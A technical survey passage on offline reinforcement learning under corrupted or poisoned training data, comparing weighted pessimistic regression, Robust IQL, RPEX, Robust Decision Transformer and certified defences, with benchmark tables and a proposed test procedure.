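Corruption still increases the pessimism bonus, because records with less weight count as less data. In the tabular case, the weights affect only the bonus. All records of one state-action pair have the same weight, so their weighted average equals their ordinary average. With G = 10 and ζ = 1,000, a pair with 10,000 records counts as having 1,000, and its bonus is about 0.2, twice the largest bias that the adversary could cause there. For a pair with 100,000 records, the bonus is about 0.02, whereas unweighted regression would need about 0.1. When features overlap,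 the weights also change the fit by reducing the influence of high-leverage records.

### A bound linear in the corruption

For problems with H steps, Ye and colleagues run pessimistic value iteration with a weighted regression at each step. For n episodes, their bound is

suboptimality gap ≲ H√(G/(Cn)) + ζ/(Cn)

The constant C measures coverage. For any two functions in the class, their mean squared difference over the data must be at least C times the square of their largest difference. For a linear critic, this condition amounts to uniform coverage. If C is of order 1/d, the best possible, the bound becomes Hd^(3/2)/√n + dζ/n. The corruption term, dζ/n, matches the lower bound. With d = 10 features, H = 5 steps, n = 1,000,000 episodes and ζ = 1,000, the two terms are about 0.16 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

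This linear dependence is consistent with the √ε bound of Zhang and colleagues for fixed datasets, which applies when the data support only one good policy. Under uniform coverage, their bound is also linear in ε. Ye and colleagues also give a version for single-policy coverage, in which a coverage coefficient replaces 1/C, but this coefficient contains the weights, which depend on ζ, so it may grow with the corruption. In the tabular case the weights cancel, which agrees with the linear rate derived earlier for a capped bonus. For critics with overlapping features, Ye and colleagues need the stronger coverage condition to remove the weights.

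A strong adversary's false states and actions would also corrupt the uncertainties, which the adversary in Ye and colleagues' work cannot corrupt.

Computing uᵢ exactly for a neural network is impractical, so in their experiments Ye and colleagues trained ten critics and used the standard deviation of the critics' predictions as the uncertainty. This method, UWMSG, had an average return of 2,213 over 12 combinations of task and attack, compared with 1,084 for MSG, the same method without weights. These are raw returns, and two of the four HalfCheetah combinations account for more than half of the difference. The theorem does not cover this version because the theoretical weights depend only on states and actions, while disagreement between trained networks also depends on the targets.

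### Why implicit Q-learning resists corruption

Yang and colleagues compared existing offline methods on corrupted data and found that implicit Q-learning (IQL) lost much less performance than methods that use pessimistic ensembles. IQL repeats three updates:

1. Fit V(s) to the Q-values of recorded actions, with a squared loss that multiplies positive residuals by 0.7 and negative ones by 0.3. This moves V towards the better recorded actions.
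2. Fit Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′) by least squares.
3. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

A critic's error can change how strongly the policy imitates a record, but the policy never searches for the action with the highest estimated value. To test whether this matters, Yang and colleagues kept the first two updates and replaced the third, the policy update, with direct maximisation of Q. With 10 per cent of each data element corrupted, the score fell almost to zero. It fell less when they changed the value fit instead.

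Imitation protects the policy only partly. Overestimating Q by 1 multiplies a record's weight by about 20 when β = 3, the setting used in the experiments. The policy can also imitate false actions.

Yang and colleagues bound the value lost to corruption by imitation errors plus

(2R_max/(1 − γ)²) √(Mζ/N)

where R_max is the largest reward, M measures coverage and N is the number of records. When at most a fraction ε of the records is corrupted and ζ ≤ εN, this term is of order √ε. With γ = 0.99, R_max = M = 1 and ζ/N = 0.01, it is 2,000, although no value can exceed 100. The proof also assumes that the learner already has the correct optimal value function. The theorem therefore supports the imitation step but says nothing about errors in the critic.

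### Heavy-tailed targets and Robust IQL

IQL fails because of its critic. On the Hopper task, random changes to 30 per cent of the next states reduced its score to 1.3, where an expert scores 100. An unclipped network can assign almost any value to an unfamiliar next state. Yang and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the critic's targets, which is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance. Altering next states raised the kurtosis sharply, while altering rewards barely changed the distribution.

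Robust IQL makes three changes to IQL. The first normalises every state coordinate by its mean and standard deviation. Earlier work had found little benefit from this on clean data, but it helped IQL under most attacks. The mean and standard deviation are not themselves robust, so one enormous value could compress all the genuine values of a coordinate into a tiny range. In this benchmark, however, noise in the current states raises the pooled variance by only about 5 per cent.

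The second change is to use the Huber loss when fitting Q. Yang and colleagues prove that if the target noise has mean zero and a finite moment of order 1 + ν, the error shrinks as N^(−ν/(1+ν)) for ν up to 1, even when the variance is infinite. With ν = 0.5, the rate is N^(−1/3). The mean-zero assumption suits symmetric faults, but an attacker can violate it by pushing all the false targets in the same direction.

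The third change is to how IQL combines critics. Standard implementations train two critics and use the lower estimate, which penalises records where their estimates differ. Under next-state corruption, repeatedly taking the minimum made the estimates increasingly negative. Robust IQL trains three or five critics and takes a low quantile. If five critics estimate 10, 11, 12, 13 and 20, the minimum is 10 and the 0.25-quantile is 11. The critics' estimates differed more on corrupted records, so the quantile lowered the values of those records more and gave them less weight in the imitation step. Unlike a pessimism bonus, this penalty applies to recorded actions that look unreliable.

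### Results on the D4RL benchmark

Yang and colleagues used D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. Their main tests covered three simulated walking and running tasks, with data recorded while another agent was learning. They altered 30 per cent of the transitions, one element at a time:

- Random attacks added noise of up to one standard deviation to each coordinate of a state, action or next state, or replaced the reward with a random number between −30 and 30.
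- Adversarial attacks changed states, actions or next states within the same limits to minimise the value assigned by a separate critic trained on clean data, or reversed the sign of the reward.

Each policy was then tested in the clean environment, and its scores were averaged over four random seeds. A score of 0 matches random behaviour. The table shows the average scores over the three tasks.

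| Altered element | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 34 | 39 | 34 | 52 |
| Action | 63 | 73 | 31 | 54 |
| Reward | 59 | 71 | 58 | 65 |
| Next state | 19 | 58 | 9 | 54 |
| Average | 44 | 60 | 33 | 56 |

The largest gain comes when next states are corrupted, which is consistent with the analysis of heavy tails. Yang and colleagues also removed one component at a time under a mixed attack. Every removal lowered the score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most.

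EDAC, a pessimistic method with an ensemble of critics, had an average score of 24 under random attacks and 22 under adversarial ones. The reported percentage losses imply average scores on clean data of roughly 75 for EDAC and 72 for Robust IQL, so performance on clean data was a poor guide to robustness. In a separate test on one task, corrupting 10 per cent of the states, rewards or next states was enough to severely reduce EDAC's performance.

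Later methods improve on some of these results. The repair method in *ADG* uses a diffusion model that learns to remove noise, and its scores come close to those on clean data. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) describes a Bayesian critic that raised the average score by 22.4 per cent when all elements were randomly corrupted at once, but was best in only 7 of 12 settings when one element was corrupted. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) reports that even robust methods fail under difficult state and mixed corruption. It improves both IQL and Robust IQL with an optimiser that looks for parameters that can change slightly with little effect on the loss.

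### When corruption continues online

Many systems train on a fixed dataset and then continue learning in the environment. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) study corruption in both phases in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*. The agent's interactions are clean, but false values enter the stored records.

One study found that corruption also makes the policy heavy-tailed, so that it gives some probability to many poor actions. In its experiments, Robust IQL had heavier tails than IQL, even though Robust IQL's critic was better protected. This matters little in offline tests, where the agent takes its most likely action, but it makes exploration inefficient.

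Their method, Robust Policy Expansion (RPEX), freezes the offline policy and trains a second one beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and the agent chooses action a with probability proportional to

exp(Q(s, a)/α) + κ · clip((Q(s, a) − V(s))/π(a | s), −10,000, 100)

where α is now a temperature and π is the policy that proposed a. The first term alone gives an earlier method, policy expansion. The second term penalises an action whose estimated value is below average, and the penalty is larger when its own policy rarely proposes it. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0.8, V is 0.9, 1/α = 3 and κ = 0.1. Without the correction, the agent picks the worse action 35 per cent of the time. If that action has a probability of 0.001 under its policy, and the better one has 0.5, the correction reduces this to about 5 per cent. The expression can become negative, so an implementation needs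 a floor at zero.

He and colleagues randomly corrupted 30 per cent of the offline data and 50 per cent of the online trajectories on the same three tasks. Robust IQL began the online phase with an average score of 58.4. Continuing to train it directly lowered the average to 54.9, ordinary policy expansion raised it to 66.6, and RPEX raised it to 75.2. Under state corruption, however, RPEX's average fell from 43 to 42 during the online phase. More updates per trajectory helped against corrupted actions but slightly reduced overall performance, and a different way of extracting the policy worked better against corrupted states. Choosing the best configuration therefore requires knowing what kind of corruption is present. RPEX also requires exact action probabilities, which many diffusion policies do not provide.

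### Sequence models without bootstrapped values

A Decision Transformer treats each trajectory as a sequence and learns to predict the next action from past states, past actions and the return-to-go, which is the total reward from the current step to the end. At deployment, the user supplies a desired return. The method does not estimate values, so it has no regression targets that contain V̂ and could spread an error to earlier fits. However, a false reward still changes the return-to-go at every earlier step of its trajectory.

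Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on small datasets in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*. They kept 10 per cent of the trajectories for the walking and running tasks and 1 per cent for a set of robot-hand tasks, and added a kitchen task that already had little data. They corrupted 30 per cent of the states, actions or rewards. The table gives average scores over all tasks and corrupted elements.

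| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (plain imitation) | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| UWMSG | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Robust IQL | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 57.8 | 54.3 |

The Robust Decision Transformer modifies the Decision Transformer in three ways. It randomly drops parts of the internal representation of each input, so that the model relies less on any single corrupted feature. It also multiplies each record's loss by exp(−βδ²), where δ is the prediction error. With β = 1, errors of 1 and 3 receive weights of 0.37 and 0.0001, so records with large errors lose almost all influence, whereas the Huber loss only caps their influence. The third change is to replace recorded actions and rewards that lie unusually far from the model's predictions. The weighting contributed most in its developers' ablations.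 Both the weighting and the replacement could also suppress genuine records of rare behaviour, which a model tends to predict badly.

Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores of UWMSG and Robust IQL to the difficulty of learning values from little data. Using a transformer as the policy improved Robust IQL considerably but did not close the gap.

Sequence models have their own weaknesses. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) cites failures in highly random environments. For example, suppose one action always earns 5, while a second earns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a return of 10 will choose the second action, although its mean return is only 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that these models may struggle to combine good parts of different trajectories. Bellman backups can do this because they pass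 values between trajectories that share a state. A sequence model is therefore most attractive when data are scarce, outcomes are nearly deterministic and the dataset already contains good complete trajectories.

No single method was best across the 2026 results. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaces 20 to 40 per cent of the actions with random ones during data collection. Its method performed best at every level on a cube task. On a maze task, ReBRAC did better than it at the lower levels but worse at 40 per cent. If the environment carried out the random actions, the records are accurate, and the test measures tolerance of poor behaviour rather than of false data.

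*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) gives less weight to actions whose recorded consequences are hard to identify. Under combined corruption on two robot benchmarks, the method's success rate fell by 6.8 and 9.8 percentage points, compared with 12.9 and 17.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) tests its algorithm under Gaussian reward noise but does not compare it with other robust methods. These studies use different tasks and kinds of corruption, so their scores cannot be used to rank the methods against each other.

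### What certified defences guarantee

A benchmark score describes only the attacks in the test. A certified defence gives a bound for every attack up to a stated size. *COPA* (2022) introduced such certificates for general offline reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues extended them to continuous actions and random environments, with two kinds of guarantee:

- A policy-level certificate gives a lower bound on the expected return after any change to at most r records.
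- An action-level certificate guarantees that the policy would choose the same action in a given state after any such change.

Both guarantees hold with high probability. The method adds noise during training so that changing a few records only slightly changes the distribution of learned policies, a property called differential privacy. Let J be the expected return of the policy trained on the original data, b the largest possible return, and p and δ the privacy parameters when r records change. One version of the policy-level lower bound on expected return after those changes is e^(−p)(J − bδ). If J = 16, p = 0.5 and δ is negligible, the certified return is 9.7. Liu and colleagues estimated J by running 50 trained policies ten times each, so this certificate requires access to the environment or a good simulator.

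An action-level certificate still applies if the dataset may already contain up to r false records, because the clean dataset is at most r changes away. Training on the clean data would therefore have produced the same certified action, though that action may still be bad.

The certified return stayed above half of its original level with up to 7.17 per cent of the trajectories poisoned on the Atari game Freeway and up to 2.05 per cent on Breakout. Liu and colleagues give about 0.008 per cent for COPA on both games. That would be less than one of their 976 Freeway trajectories, so the COPA figure presumably refers to a larger dataset.

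These are percentages of trajectories. Liu and colleagues found that the same guarantee held for about ten times as many altered transitions as altered trajectories. For Freeway, this would be about 700 of two million transitions, or 0.035 per cent. Benchmarks that corrupt 30 per cent of transitions far exceed this. The added noise also lowered clean performance. With one learning algorithm, the average Freeway score fell from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9, and the Breakout score fell from 385 to 268 at the highest noise level.

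### A test procedure

A test for robustness to corrupted training data needs at least these steps:

1. Train the method on clean data and report its returns, alongside behaviour cloning and an ordinary critic with clipped targets.
2. Corrupt states, actions, rewards and next states separately, then all together.
3. For each element, use random changes and adaptive changes, which take account of the tested method's own critic, filters and thresholds.
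4. Vary the fraction of altered records and the size of the changes independently.
5. Choose all settings without using returns from the clean environment.
6. Report the worst result as well as the average, and repeat the test with different training seeds and different corrupted records.

Clean returns matter because a method that performs poorly even on clean data can still show a small percentage loss. Behaviour cloning lost only 0.4 per cent under Yang and colleagues' random attacks, but its average score was 24. Training-data corruption also needs its own tests, because the offline track of *RobustRLlib* (2026), a new benchmark library, mainly covers shifts between training and deployment conditions.

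The storage format affects what a test of false states measures. Yang and colleagues altered the two states in a transition independently, so an altered state could still be checked against its second copy. Xu and colleagues stored each state only once, which rules out that check.

Weak attacks make a method look more robust than it is. The reward attacks on D4RL are weak because they choose records uniformly at random. Replacing 30 per cent of rewards with random numbers centred on zero multiplies every state-action pair's average reward by 0.7, and reversing the sign of 30 per cent multiplies it by 0.4. Scaling all rewards by the same positive number does not change the best policy, so ordinary least squares would still find it with enough data and a suitable critic. In the earlier two-action example, by contrast, 50 targeted changes among 1,000 records were enough to hide which action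 was better.

The adversarial attack on states was also far from a worst case. Robust IQL scored 52 under it but only 39 under random noise of the same size, probably because the attack targeted a different critic. By contrast, *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) found that targeted changes usually did much more damage than random ones at matched settings.

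The size of the changes can matter as much as their number. On two of the tasks, doubling the size of random changes left Robust IQL's average at about 71, but doubling the size of adversarial changes lowered it from 66 to 47. For adversarial changes to actions, the average fell from 65 to 16. A test should also include changes just below the method's thresholds, because a filter may miss them.

Tuning can make a method look more robust than it is, even when the attacks are strong. Yang and colleagues searched over 24 combinations of ensemble size, quantile and Huber threshold. The settings they chose differ by task and attack, with thresholds ranging from 0.1 to 3. A user who does not know which element is corrupted cannot choose settings this way. Selecting settings by their clean returns also favors those that scored well by luck. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation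 of 10, an average over four seeds has a standard error of 5. The best of 24 equally good settings would then appear about 10 points better than it is.

A fairer test is to choose one configuration using some tasks and attacks, then keep it fixed for the others. If the user must tune on the corrupted dataset, a median or trimmed prediction error on held-out records is less sensitive to false targets than a mean. However, a low prediction error does not guarantee a good policy, and Lobo and colleagues showed that poisoned data can also distort the off-policy estimates that could rank policies directly. A small set of audited trajectories can provide a check that does not depend on the suspect records.
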